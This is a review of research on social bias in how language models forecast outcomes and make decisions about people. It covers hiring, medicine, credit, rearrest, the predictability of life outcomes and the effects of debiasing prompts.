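*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had to learn about groups by choosing among them. Each model advised the mayor of a fictional city for 40 rounds. In each round it filled a job, such as doctor or janitor, from four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It was told immediately whether the hire had succeeded, and its goal was to make as many successful hires as possible. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model was not told this.

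The researchers sorted the jobs into four types by how much competence and warmth people associate with them. They measured segregation on a scale from 0, where every group is spread evenly over the four types, to 2, where each group works in only one type.

| Who did the hiring | Segregation score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
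| Average of leading models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The groups that ended up as doctors or janitors varied between runs, so the models were not reproducing an association from their training data. Nor were they exaggerating a real difference, because the groups did not differ. Newer and larger models segregated more than their predecessors, and Claude Sonnet 4's score was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Asking a model to reason step by step lowered the score in most cases, though the drop was often not statistically significant. The two models trained to reason, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, segregated far more than people did.

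In this game, a model can segregate even when it reasons correctly about probability. Suppose it initially treats every success rate as equally likely. After one successful Tufa doctor, Bayes' rule gives the next Tufa doctor a 67% chance of success and an untried Weki only 50%, so choosing the Tufa again gives the next hire the best chance of succeeding. With a true success rate of 90%, the second hire will probably succeed too, and even one failure after two successes leaves the estimate at 60%, still above 50%. The model may therefore never hire a Weki and find out that they are just as good. A model that learns more accurately from its results could segregate more, and Wu and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation for the newer models' higher scores.

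Their other experiments are consistent with this. When they cut the success rate to 10%, early hires usually failed, the models tried other groups, and segregation generally fell. Segregation also fell in a version about resettling refugees when the prompt gave more facts about each person. Adding both age and education reduced the segregation score by an average of 0.70, and adding both hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4, did not consistently improve with more facts.

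The game mostly measures decisions, but one version also tested beliefs. Each group had a success rate of 90% in one type of job and of 85%, 80% and 75% in the other three. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a type of job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the rounds to 80 did not help, but the models still had too little evidence to know the answer. Eighty rounds provide an average of only five hires for each combination of group and job type, and reliably distinguishing a success rate of 90% from one of 75% takes about 100 hires of each group. Low confidence would have been the sensible response, but the question did not allow the models to express it.

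Nobody seems to have run the game with the success rates in the prompt. If the prompt gave a 90% success rate for every group, early results would carry no information about the groups, and a model that still assigned all the Weki to janitors' jobs would have a preference that the evidence could not explain.

### When the prompt leaves the group difference open

No study seems to have given models only the overall rate of a life outcome and compared their forecasts for each group with that group's true rate. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, August 2026) tested the underlying skill of giving group-linked information the right weight. It also covers the newest models in any of these experiments: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-max and GPT-5.6 Terra. No comparable test of models released in late 2026 appears to exist yet.

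Each prompt describes two simulated patients using numbers with clinical names, and the model chooses which patient should have priority. Some of the numbers always predict the patient's risk. Others, called proxies, tend to be higher in one of two groups, but the prompt never mentions the groups. Wu and Xiao replace one patient's proxies with the values the patient would have had in the other group, and record how much this changes the chance that the model chooses that patient. They compare this change with the change in a Bayesian regression fitted to the same 80 example patients that the model sees.

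When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression learned to ignore them, and its choices did not change on average. Claude's choices changed by 21 percentage points, DeepSeek's by 24, Qwen's by 25 and GPT-5.6 Terra's by 29. Wu and Xiao then made the proxies more and more predictive, until the regression's choices changed by 23 points. The models adjusted much less. For each extra point of change in the regression's choices, the change in the models' choices grew by an average of 0.05 points for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, and by 0.28 points in a repeated measurement of GPT-5.6 Terra.

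DeepSeek's figure was 24 points when the correct figure was 0, and 21 points when it was about 23. A researcher who tested only the second case would have concluded that DeepSeek weighted the proxies almost perfectly.

The models never saw a group label, so something other than a stereotype could be the cause. They may treat any higher number as a sign of greater need, which would favour whichever group has the higher numbers. To test this, Wu and Xiao converted the useless proxies into four categories and showed them either as levels 1 to 4 or as arbitrary two-letter codes. The table shows by how many percentage points the models' choices changed.

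| Model | Levels 1 to 4 | Arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 |

The levels had more influence in all four models, although the difference for DeepSeek could be due to chance. Much of the effect therefore comes from how the information is presented. Credit scores, income bands and deprivation indices all have this ordered form, and their values differ between social groups.

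The labels on the numbers also mattered. In prompts without examples, Wu and Xiao replaced the medical labels on the same useless numbers with labels about neighbourhood and occupation, and the numbers' influence fell by between 7 points for DeepSeek and 21 for Claude. The models may have been cautious about social information, or they may have responded to what the labels meant, since a higher "community health index" suggests that a patient needs less help. Adding the 80 examples removed most of Claude's apparent caution. The influence of the socially labelled numbers rose from −1 point to 19, although the examples contained no evidence that these numbers predicted anything.

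In one condition, the prompt stated the scoring rule, so the models did not have to learn it. They did better, and the proxies no longer had any effect. This is the closest thing to evidence that a stated figure can override a group-linked cue, but a complete rule leaves less room for judgment than a base rate does.

Wu and Xiao also tested Claude on real hospital records, asking which of two discharged patients to call first. The prompt did not mention race. When they replaced each patient's type of insurance and route of admission with values typical of another race, Claude's choices changed by an average of only 0.2 points. This small average concealed a strong response to one marker of class. When they changed the insurance from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private company, to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, the choices changed by 40 points. The rule that determined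 the correct answers supported a change of about 10. Claude may have been drawing on real knowledge about Medicaid patients, or on a stereotype about poor ones.

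## Do forecasts for individuals change with their group?

Researchers have asked language models which people are more likely to fall ill, earn a high income or commit another crime, and who should get a loan. The answers often change with a person's race, sex or class, though not always in the direction of a stereotype. None of the prompts in these studies contained a base rate, so the models relied on their own estimates of how common the outcome is in each group. A gap between the answers for two groups is then an error only if it differs from the real gap, which few of the studies measured.

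### Illness

Chan and Kwek (2025), in *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk*, asked GPT-4o mini which of two patients had the higher cardiovascular risk. The patients differed in sex or race. In a second version of each question, both patients had the same additional problem, such as diabetes, depression or smoking.

The model rated Black or South Asian patients at higher risk than white patients, whatever additional problem the patients had. It mostly rated men at higher risk than women, but those answers were less stable. When both patients had depression, its answer changed from men being at higher risk to no difference. When it compared the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat, its answer was no difference between men and women who didn't smoke, and higher risk for men among smokers. Only two of the three runs agreed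 on each of these stroke comparisons.

If two patients share a health problem that is equally strong evidence for both, it should not change which of them is at higher risk, because it multiplies both patients' odds by the same number. That ranking should change only if the problem is stronger evidence for one group. Chan and Kwek cite research that depression raises women's risk of heart disease more than men's, so the model may have been right to change its answer from "men" to "no difference".

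The race results may also be in the right direction, since studies of large populations find different rates of heart disease across ethnic groups. But the answers show only which patient the model rates as higher risk, not by how much. A model that puts the two patients' risks at 10.1% and 10% would give the same answer as one that puts them at 20% and 10%. The percentages that GPT-4o mini gave unprompted were not much help either, because in 8 of 18 answers about patients of unstated sex and race, it gave a risk of 10–20% whatever the patient's condition.

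In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put similar questions about childhood obesity to seven newer models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3. Each prompt described two ten-year-olds as differing in one characteristic, with all other conditions equal. The questions covered six topics, such as diet, sleep and family history. The table shows the number of topics on which each model named the first child as being at higher risk when both children shared a risk factor.

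| Model | Black over white | Hispanic over white | Low-income over high-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GLM | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Grok | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6 | 6 |

These directions match the real rates. Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States than among white children, and low income is one of the best-established risk factors. But the phrase "all other conditions are equal" is ambiguous. If it means that the two children eat the same food, sleep the same hours and live in similar neighbourhoods, much of what makes the group rates differ is gone, and "equal risk" may be the best answer. If it means only that the prompt contains no other information about the children, the child from the group with the higher rate is at higher risk.

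The models seem to have interpreted the phrase differently. ChatGPT answered "equal" in 64% of all its comparisons, while DeepSeek and Gemini never did. The audit shows that models differ on whether a group label should affect a forecast, but not which of them is wrong. It also can't detect exaggeration, because it recorded no probabilities.

Adding the shared risk factor changed the majority answer in 81 of 252 comparisons. Some of those changes are probably noise, since each majority came from only three runs. The answer changed most often when one child lived in a city and the other in the countryside, in 52% of those comparisons. The real evidence on this difference is mixed. DeepSeek mostly put the urban child at higher risk, while Claude and Qwen chose the rural child on all six topics.

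The same models rarely brought up group differences when a question described a child without any group label. At most 22% of any model's answers mentioned that risk varies by sex, race, income or place. How much group membership affects a model's answer therefore depends heavily on whether the question draws attention to it.

One model gave contradictory answers about which groups have a higher risk of diabetes. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B a person's race, ethnicity or sex, with no medical facts, and asked about the risk of type 2 diabetes. Diagnosed diabetes in the United States is most common among Black adults and least common among white adults. The model sometimes wrote that Black and Hispanic people have the higher rate, and sometims that white people do,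 citing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the false claim. It also contradicted itself on whether men or women are at lower risk. A larger model might be more consistent, but an audit of this one based on a single question could have found a bias in either direction.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B to predict diabetes from real hospital notes, with a smaller model checking its reasoning. In a test on 712 patients from one hospital, the system flagged Black patients 10 percentage points more often than other patients, and white patients 9 points less often. Half of the 712 had diabetes, and the researchers had matched patients with and without it on age, sex and race. The matching was meant to remove any racial difference in prevalence, so such a difference can't justify the gap within this sample. But the models had no information about the matching,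 and a similar gap might be correct among ordinary patients. The gap also benefited Black patients, because the system caught 8 points more of those who went on to have diabetes.

### Forecasts and recommendations

Some of the largest audits in medicine test what models recommend rather than what they predict. Wang and colleagues describe one by Omar and colleagues, who collected more than 1.7 million outputs from nine models about emergency-department cases. When a case labeled the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, the models more often recommended urgent care or invasive procedures that clinical reasoning did not support.

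That result doesn't show that the models forecast worse outcomes for these patients. A model could give two patients the same 12% risk of a serious condition but recommend a scan above 10% for one and above 15% for the other, so only the first would get the scan. A model could also give two patients different forecasts but the same advice, if both forecasts fall on the same side of the cut-off.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study of digestive complaints. Ten models read 100 cases, each in one version with no demographic label and 33 versions with one. The clearest differences were in referrals for a mental health assessment. Compared with the unlabelled version, the odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients, 1.49 times as high for low-income patients and 1.48 times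 as high for unemployed patients. If the models referred 30% of unlabelled patients, for example, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean they referred 41% of homeless Black patients.

Mental illness is more common among homeless people, so a higher forecast could justify some of the extra referrals. But the researchers did not ask how likely each patient was to have a mental illness. Without that estimate, the odds ratio could reflect an accurate forecast, an exaggerated one, or a greater tendency to refer poor patients at the same level of risk.

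*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) compares models' predictions of who is likely to be selected with their judgments of who should be. It uses separate prompts to ask for each, across 697 scenarios in which two candidates have identical qualifications but belong to different groups. In one scenario, two applicants who differ only in race compete for an interview for a field service technician job. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the employer would pick the white applicant, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other applicant when asked to decide.

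Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the two candidates equally 55 percentage points more often when asked who should be selected than when asked who was likely to be selected, and Opus 4.6 did so 52 points more often. GPT-5.5 treated them equally 14 points less often when asked who should be selected, but that difference nearly disappeared once the researchers removed an instruction to pick one person.

A model that predicts success for the white applicant is forecasting how employers behave, and field experiments with matched applications have found that employers discriminate. The forecast may be accurate even though a decision based on it would be unfair. Its degree of accuracy is unclear because the benchmark records only which applicant comes out ahead, not by how much. A model that gave the white applicant a 51% chance could receive the same score as one that gave him 95%.

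The decisions also depended on the candidates' order. The white or otherwise privileged candidate came first in the main experiment, and all six models favoured whoever came first when they had to choose between identical candidates. When Bhargava and colleagues averaged over both orders, the models leaned towards the marginalised candidate.

### Income and work

Researchers can compare income forecasts with real people's incomes. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's census study covered five outcomes: income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and commute length. The prompt stated that the person had answered a survey of US residents in 2018, which identified the population but did not include the base rate. The study found that the models ranked people well, although the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters were poorly calibrated.

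Calibration also differed by race. When an instruction-tuned model gave Black respondents and others the same score for a high income, the Black respondents had a high income more often. For example, if a model gave 100 Black respondents and 100 others a 30% chance of earning above $50,000, 40 of the Black respondents and 30 of the others might actually earn that much. The models underestimated the incomes of Black respondents, in line with a common stereotype.

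A true difference in average income can't justify this pattern. It would justify lower scores for Black respondents on average, but people with the same score should still have the same chance of a high income. General overconfidence can't explain the pattern either. If a model pushed everyone's forecast towards 0% or 100% by the same rule, two people with the same score would still have the same chance of a high income, whatever their race.

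Besides the race label, other facts in the prompts could also explain the error, such as occupation and education, which differ between groups on average. A model that underestimated what people in certain occupations earn would underestimate the incomes of any group concentrated in them, even if it ignored race. Cruz and colleagues compared different real people, not versions of the same record. Changing only the race in each record would show how much of the error comes from the label.

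Later work with similar data has concentrated on measuring the knowledge in language models. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) used the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of US households, to test forecasts of wages, homeownership, drinking and smoking. It measures a language model's knowledge as the number of survey respondents a conventional statistical model would need to predict equally well. That number was about 600 for homeownership and about 20 for hourly wages. Twenty people are far too few to estimate how pay varies with sex, race, education and region together, so if a language model with that little knowledge forecasts very different wages for two similar workers, the difference is poorly supported.

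*LifeSentence* (2026) trained a language model on life histories from a long-running survey, written out as sentences. The model's predictions were competitive with those of other methods. The paper warns that the model inherits social biases from its original training text, and that developers need a way to measure its uncertainty before anyone applies it to individuals.

Studies of hiring mostly measure decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often 13 models would call back men and women. The gap was 5.8 percentage points for 2024's Claude 3 Haiku and less than 0.7 points for each of the four models released in 2026. GPT-3.5 had a gap of 1.9 points in the opposite direction. Callback rates differed much more between models than between men and women, ranging from 25% to 91% overall. The small gaps in newer models are encouraging, but they don't show what the models would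 forecast about an applicant's performance or risk of losing the job.

### Credit

The loan experiment in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2024; revised 2025) used very short prompts. A Black or white man with a given credit score walks into a bank, and the model decides whether to approve the loan or what interest rate to charge. Only the man's race changed between versions, and the credit scores ranged from 500 to 850.

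Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave Black applicants higher rates than white applicants when their credit scores were below 600. The gap shrank as scores improved, and above 650 the two groups received similar rates. At low scores, though, the model was considerably more confident about approving Black applicants than white applicants with the same score.

A single belief about default risk can't easily explain both answers. A lender who thought Black applicants were more likely to default would charge them more interest, but would also be more reluctant to lend to them. A real lender might approve a larger number of risky loans because it can charge more for them, but the prompts covered approval and interest separately. Training against discrimination may have affected the model's yes-or-no answers more than its numerical ones, though the experiment did not test this. Someone who audited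 only the approval answers would have concluded that the model favoured Black applicants.

Cook and Kazinnik count any change in a model's answer as bias if only the race has changed, whether or not default rates differ. They report that the gaps in their experiments exceeded those in real US mortgages, where minority borrowers pay about 0.07 to 0.08 percentage points more than others after researchers account for observable risk. But they did not ask the models to forecast default, so the models' answers cannot be compared with a correct one.

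A true difference in risk between groups could in principle justify different forecasts for two people with the same credit score. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), which audited an online lender and did not involve language models, points out that groups may still differ in risk after a lender has accounted for everything else it knows. A score that ignores race and sex can then be too high for one group and too low for another.

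The same audit found that information about race and sex added almost nothing to the ranking of borrowers by risk. The researchers built one risk model that ignored race and sex and another that used estimates of them. The first gave a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter 66.5% of the time, and the second did so 66.7% of the time. But both models had all the lender's information, and race could be more informative when the only other fact is a credit score, as in Cook and Kazinnik's prompts.

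### Arrest

*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) compares forecasts from three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo) with COMPAS scores and human judgments for 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is a commercial tool that courts there had used to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The human judgments came from an earlier study that asked members of the public about the same defendants.

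The prompt listed the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and the model had to predict, yes or no, whether this person would commit another crime within two years. One of the two versions also included the defendant's race. Police arrested 47.6% of the defendants again within two years, but neither version included this figure.

All three models answered "yes" more often than the real rate of rearrest, while the public and COMPAS came close to it. The excess was largest for Hispanic defendants, smaller for white defendants and smallest for Black defendants. Black defendants still received the most "yes" answers, almost 50% more than either other group, because their recorded rate of rearrest was also the highest. The difference in recorded rates can therefore explain part of the gap in "yes" answers between groups, but not the excess over each group's own rate. The excess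 also doesn't fit the simple explanation that the models exaggerate the danger from Black defendants.

The models may have given this excess of "yes" answers without overestimating the risk. Suppose a model gives 70 defendants a 55% chance of rearrest and another 30 a 30% chance. These probabilities imply 47.5 rearrests, almost exactly the true number, yet the model answers "yes" for 70 of the 100 people. When the true rate is this close to 50%, small differences in estimated risk can change the answer for many people. Asking for a probability for each defendant would have shown whether the models overestimated the risk or the yes-or-no format caused the excess.

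Adding race to the prompt changed the results in no consistent direction. It made GPT-4o more accurate for white and Hispanic defendants but not for Black defendants, and it made Llama more accurate for Hispanic and Black defendants. Overall, the models were less accurate than COMPAS by under two percentage points, and no more accurate than the public.

Adding a photograph also changed the models' answers, and accuracy rose, although the photograph contained no information about the defendant. The pictures came from a research database of faces, and earlier researchers had matched them to defendants by race, sex and age. Mallari and colleagues doubt that the models learned anything from the faces. They think that including any image changed how the models answered. The prompts with photographs also told the model that it was a judge, because GPT-4o otherwise refused to answer most of them.

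Arrests are an imperfect record of crime, and many other recorded outcomes have a related problem because earlier decisions helped produce them. Suppose that 20% of children in each of two groups would come to harm without help. If caseworkers helped half of the families in one group and none in the other, and help halves the risk, the records would show rates of 15% and 20%. Forecasts could match both rates, but the 15% forecast would be too low for a caseworker who needs to know a child's risk without help.

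Language models often miss this problem. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that predict risk in child welfare, health care and employment. Without a hint, none of the six older models allowed for the effect of past decisions on outcomes in child welfare or health care. The five newer models did so in 23% of their answers on child welfare and 2% of those on health care. When the prompt explained this effect, the newer models nearly always wrote a suitable program. The study tested programming rather than forecasts about named individuals, but a forecaster also has to allow for this effect.

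### How far should a forecast move from the base rate?

The evidence suggests that people's lives are hard to predict. If they were easy to predict, a good forecaster would give most people a risk close to 0% or 100%, and large gaps between individuals would be normal. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used information about US children from birth to age nine to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, ranging from school suspension to household income. For each outcome, the researchers trained up to 15,160 conventional statistical models on a pool of more than 15,000 variables.

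They measured success with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model did no better than predicting the average. The median R² across outcomes was 0.03, and R² was zero or below for 31% of outcomes. The median improvement over a model with a single variable was only 0.01.

R² also determines how widely good forecasts should vary. If forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome are calibrated, then

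standard deviation of the forecasts = √(R² × base rate × (1 − base rate))

With a base rate of 10% and an R² of 0.03, this is √(0.03 × 0.10 × 0.90), or 5.2 percentage points, so a typical forecast would be about five points from the base rate. The table compares the median outcome with the median for the most predictable tenth of outcomes, which had an R² of 0.35.

| R² | Spread with a 10% base rate | Spread with a 50% base rate |
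|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 5.2 points | 8.7 points |
| 0.35 | 17.7 points | 29.6 points |

The same arithmetic limits how far two groups' average forecasts can properly differ. If the groups are the same size, the gap can't exceed twice the standard deviation, which is 10.4 points in the first case. It reaches that limit only if the forecasts depend on group membership alone. If half of a workforce has a 12% risk of losing their jobs and the other half has an 8% risk, membership alone gives an R² of less than 0.005. A group difference that matters for policy can therefore be almost useless for predicting what happens to one person.

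These figures come from 2,121 families at one stage of life, so they may not apply more widely. Some outcomes that tend to persist from one survey to the next were much easier to predict, with an R² of 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other and 0.53 for household income. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines an earlier competition that used the same survey and argues that low scores do not prove that lives are inherently unpredictable. Better data might improve forecasts. The scores do suggest that forecasts based on the data usually available will be weak, particularly for young people and marginalised groups.

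In a Dutch competition, 147 researchers used better data to try to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*). Some models used a detailed survey, and others used government records on the whole population. The competition scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted.

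The best model scored 0.76 on the survey and 0.59 on the government records. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes it easier to score high, but the survey score was still slightly higher after the researchers adjusted for this. Part of the remaining error is due to chance, since nobody can know in which month a couple will conceive. The researchers simulated conception, pregnancy and failed contraception, and estimated that even a perfect model of people's circumstances would score about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey.

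The type of information mattered more than the amount. A model that used only age, sex, education, partnership and existing children scored 0.25 on the survey. One that used only people's own answers about whether and when they intended to have children scored 0.64. Good information specific to a person can therefore justify a forecast far from the base rate, but demographic facts alone rarely do. Of the people the best model of the government records predicted would have a child, 55% did, compared with 15% of everyone.

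Language models had no special advantage in the competition. One fine-tuned on life histories scored 0.57 on the government records, just below the best conventional model's 0.59. Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026) describe a similar model, Cruijff, in *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*. They turned the records of six million Dutch residents into written "books of life" and trained an open language model to predict births from them. Cruijff beat a simple demographic benchmark, and it improved when the books also contained a conventional model's predictions. It could therefore use a good statistical estimate in its input. This is encouraging for prompts that state a base rate, although a group's rate is less informative than a prediction for one person.

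A forecast that stays near the base rate is different from an answer that always gives the most common outcome. Suppose workers in one group have a 12% risk of losing their jobs and workers in another have an 8% risk. A model that gives only the most likely outcome will predict that everyone keeps their job, which removes the four-point gap between the groups. If the risks are 52% and 48%, the same model will predict that everyone in the first group loses their job and nobody in the second does, which turns a four-point gap into a 100-point gap.

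This may help to explain why studies of simulated people reach different conclusions about group differences. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely Preserve Its Socioeconomic Structure*, Powdthavee (2026) found that models greatly understate how much people's well-being varies but mostly keep the pattern of differences between social and economic groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that models greatly exaggerate how much group membership determines people's answers. When the researchers grouped international survey answers by country, three of the four models overstated the importance of country in nearly all of the 32 combinations of question and country tested. In both studies, the simulated people resemble one another too closely. Whether the differences between groups survive, disappear or grow depends partly on how near each group is to the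 point where its most common answer changes. Asking for a probability avoids that problem, provided the model doesn't assign close to 100% to its most likely answer.

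## What happens when developers or users try to remove the bias?

Some gaps between groups are the reverse of the stereotype. Mistral 7B was more confident about approving Black loan applicants than white applicants with the same low credit score, and four models invented mostly female chefs. One possible reason is that developers train models not to penalize people for their race or sex, which can distort forecasts in new ways.

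Suppose a prompt correctly states that 12% of workers in one group and 8% in another lose their jobs each year. A model might avoid group differences by forecasting 10% for everyone, overcorrect by giving the first group the lower risk, or decline to judge by refusing or answering 50%. The 50% answer looks the most neutral but is by far the least accurate. Its error in log-odds is 1.99 for the first group and 2.44 for the second, compared with 0.20 and 0.25 for the 10% forecast.

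### Gaps that changed direction

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the audit that compared callbacks for men and women, also tested for racial differences. It gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans.

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, called back applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, compared with a gap of 1.6 points in a field experiment with 108 large US employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no clear gap. Two of those nine results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

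Percentage points overstate the reversal because the models called back very different shares of applicants. GPT-3.5 called back 91%, while Llama 3.1 8B, which had the 3.01-point gap, called back 42%. In log-odds, the gaps are about 0.26 and 0.12, so GPT-3.5's bias towards white-sounding names was about twice as strong as the largest bias in the other direction.

A model with no average gap between the two groups could still deny an individual applicant a callback because of a name. GPT-5.4 mini made different decisions about the two applicants in 1,775 pairs, or 7% of the total. It favoured the white-sounding name in 871 of those pairs and the Black-sounding name in 904.

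The researchers suspect that changes in how developers train models to behave caused the reversal. They did not test this, and one model from 2023 is weak evidence about a generation of models. Comparing one model before and after such training would be more informative. The audit also measured decisions rather than forecasts.

### Ignoring a true difference

Models can also become reluctant to acknowledge real differences between groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault, so a model could do well on them by ignoring group membership.

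The researchers' own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Some questions are factual, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation or which religious group an employer may legally favour for a particular job. Others depend on values, such as which of two insults does more harm. The researchers use "difference awareness" to mean the share of correct answers on the questions that call for a distinction. Guessing would give a score of about 33%.

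Ten models were tested in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 95% on existing fairness tests but rarely above 75% on the new measures. Models with better general knowledge were better at telling the two kinds of question apart but did not have greater difference awareness.

The researchers then gave three of the larger models four standard instructions for reducing bias, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, including on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither sex was. The main exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could claim asylum. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups when they should not have.

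The factual results matter most for forecasting, because a model that answers that group rates are equal when they differ will have difficulty forecasting correctly for members of those groups. But multiple-choice answers show only whether a model identifies a difference, not whether it gets the size right.

### Do models lack awareness or avoid using it?

In a reply titled *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) argue that models do recognise group differences but fall back on equal treatment because that rule is easier to apply. They therefore have the model first answer whether group membership matters in the situation, and then answer the original question.

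The two-step prompt was tested on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, using the four sets of questions about values. It produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. In most cases, it beat even a prompt that included two solved examples from the same set.

However, the gain sometimes came from distinguishing between groups more often in general. One set of questions is about whether to make extra efforts to recruit Black or white Americans into an occupation. In the answer key, such efforts are justified only where a group is underrepresented. The table gives GPT-5.6 Luna's scores on this set. The column for equal treatment can be calculated from the other two, since each kind of question makes up half the set.

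| Prompt | Correct when groups should be distinguished | Correct when they should be treated alike | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 76.8% | 44.0% | 60.4% |
| Instruction to avoid bias and stereotypes | 4.8% | 100.0% | 52.4% |
| Two steps | 89.7% | 14.0% | 51.9% |

The model almost always chose equal treatment when instructed to avoid bias, and almost always chose a group when given the two-step prompt. Neither prompt made it better at telling the situations apart. The two-step prompt raised overall accuracy by 9 to 12 points on two of the other sets, which concern harmful assumptions and harmful phrases, but lowered it by 7 points on the fourth, which concerns cultural appropriation.

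The instruction to avoid bias came after the model had answered once, so part of the drop could come from being asked again. A control repeated the question without an instruction, but the paper's tables list the results in conflicting orders, so the control score could be either 63.1% or 6.4%. The higher figure is more likely, because the corresponding scores for two small Qwen models are almost the same as their scores on the question alone.

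If the first step worked by helping the model judge the situation, giving it the wrong answer to that step should lower its score. This happened on the recruitment questions, where GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness was 91.6% with the right answer supplied and 41.6% with the wrong one. On harmful phrases, the score barely changed, from 43.9% with the right answer to 42.7% with the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues also found groups of artificial neurons in seven open models that affected the answers. Disabling those linked to distinguishing between groups cut difference awareness by 14.2 points, while disabling randomly chosen neurons cut it by 1.4. But they found these neurons by comparing prompts that contained the label "difference" with prompts that contained "liberty", so some may respond to the label itself.

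The reply makes it plausible that models contain more information about group differences than their first answers show. But it leaves out the factual questions, because a model could get those wrong when it lacks the information. The earlier finding that instructions against bias can produce answers denying a true difference therefore remains untested in newer models.

### Declining to judge

Arnold and colleagues measured what is lost when a model declines to judge someone. Their experiment is about how much weight a model gives a person's report, not what it forecasts about that person's life. But forecasts often depend on such reports, as when a patient describes symptoms or a borrower explains a missed payment.

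The experiment is a guessing game with two urns. One contains mostly red chips, and the other contains the same proportion of blue ones. The prompt gives the contents of the urns and the probability that each was chosen. The model sees one chip from the chosen urn, and another player draws a second chip and reports its colour. The model estimates the probability that the report is true, and then the probability that the chosen urn is the mostly red one. Reports are true 80% of the time, but the model is not told this.

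Suppose each urn is equally likely, 70% of the chips in the red urn and 30% in the blue urn are red, and the model sees a red chip. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the red urn is 70%. The other player also reports red. If the player is right 80% of the time, the chance of a red report is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, with the red urn and 38% with the blue one. The likelihood ratio is 62/38, or 1.63, which raises the probability of the red urn to 79%. If the model instead puts the player's reliability at 50%, a red report is equally likely with either urn, so the probability stays at 70%.

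The researchers varied only the description of the player. They used 22 descriptions and ten combinations of model and reasoning effort, and the table gives results for some of these combinations. They count a reliability of exactly 50% as declining to assess the player. Many answers were exactly 50%, but almost none were between 50% and 60%, so declining seems to be a separate choice rather than the low end of a scale of trust.

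| Model and reasoning effort | Declined, Black player | Declined, white player | Reliability when assessed, Black player | Reliability when assessed, white player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
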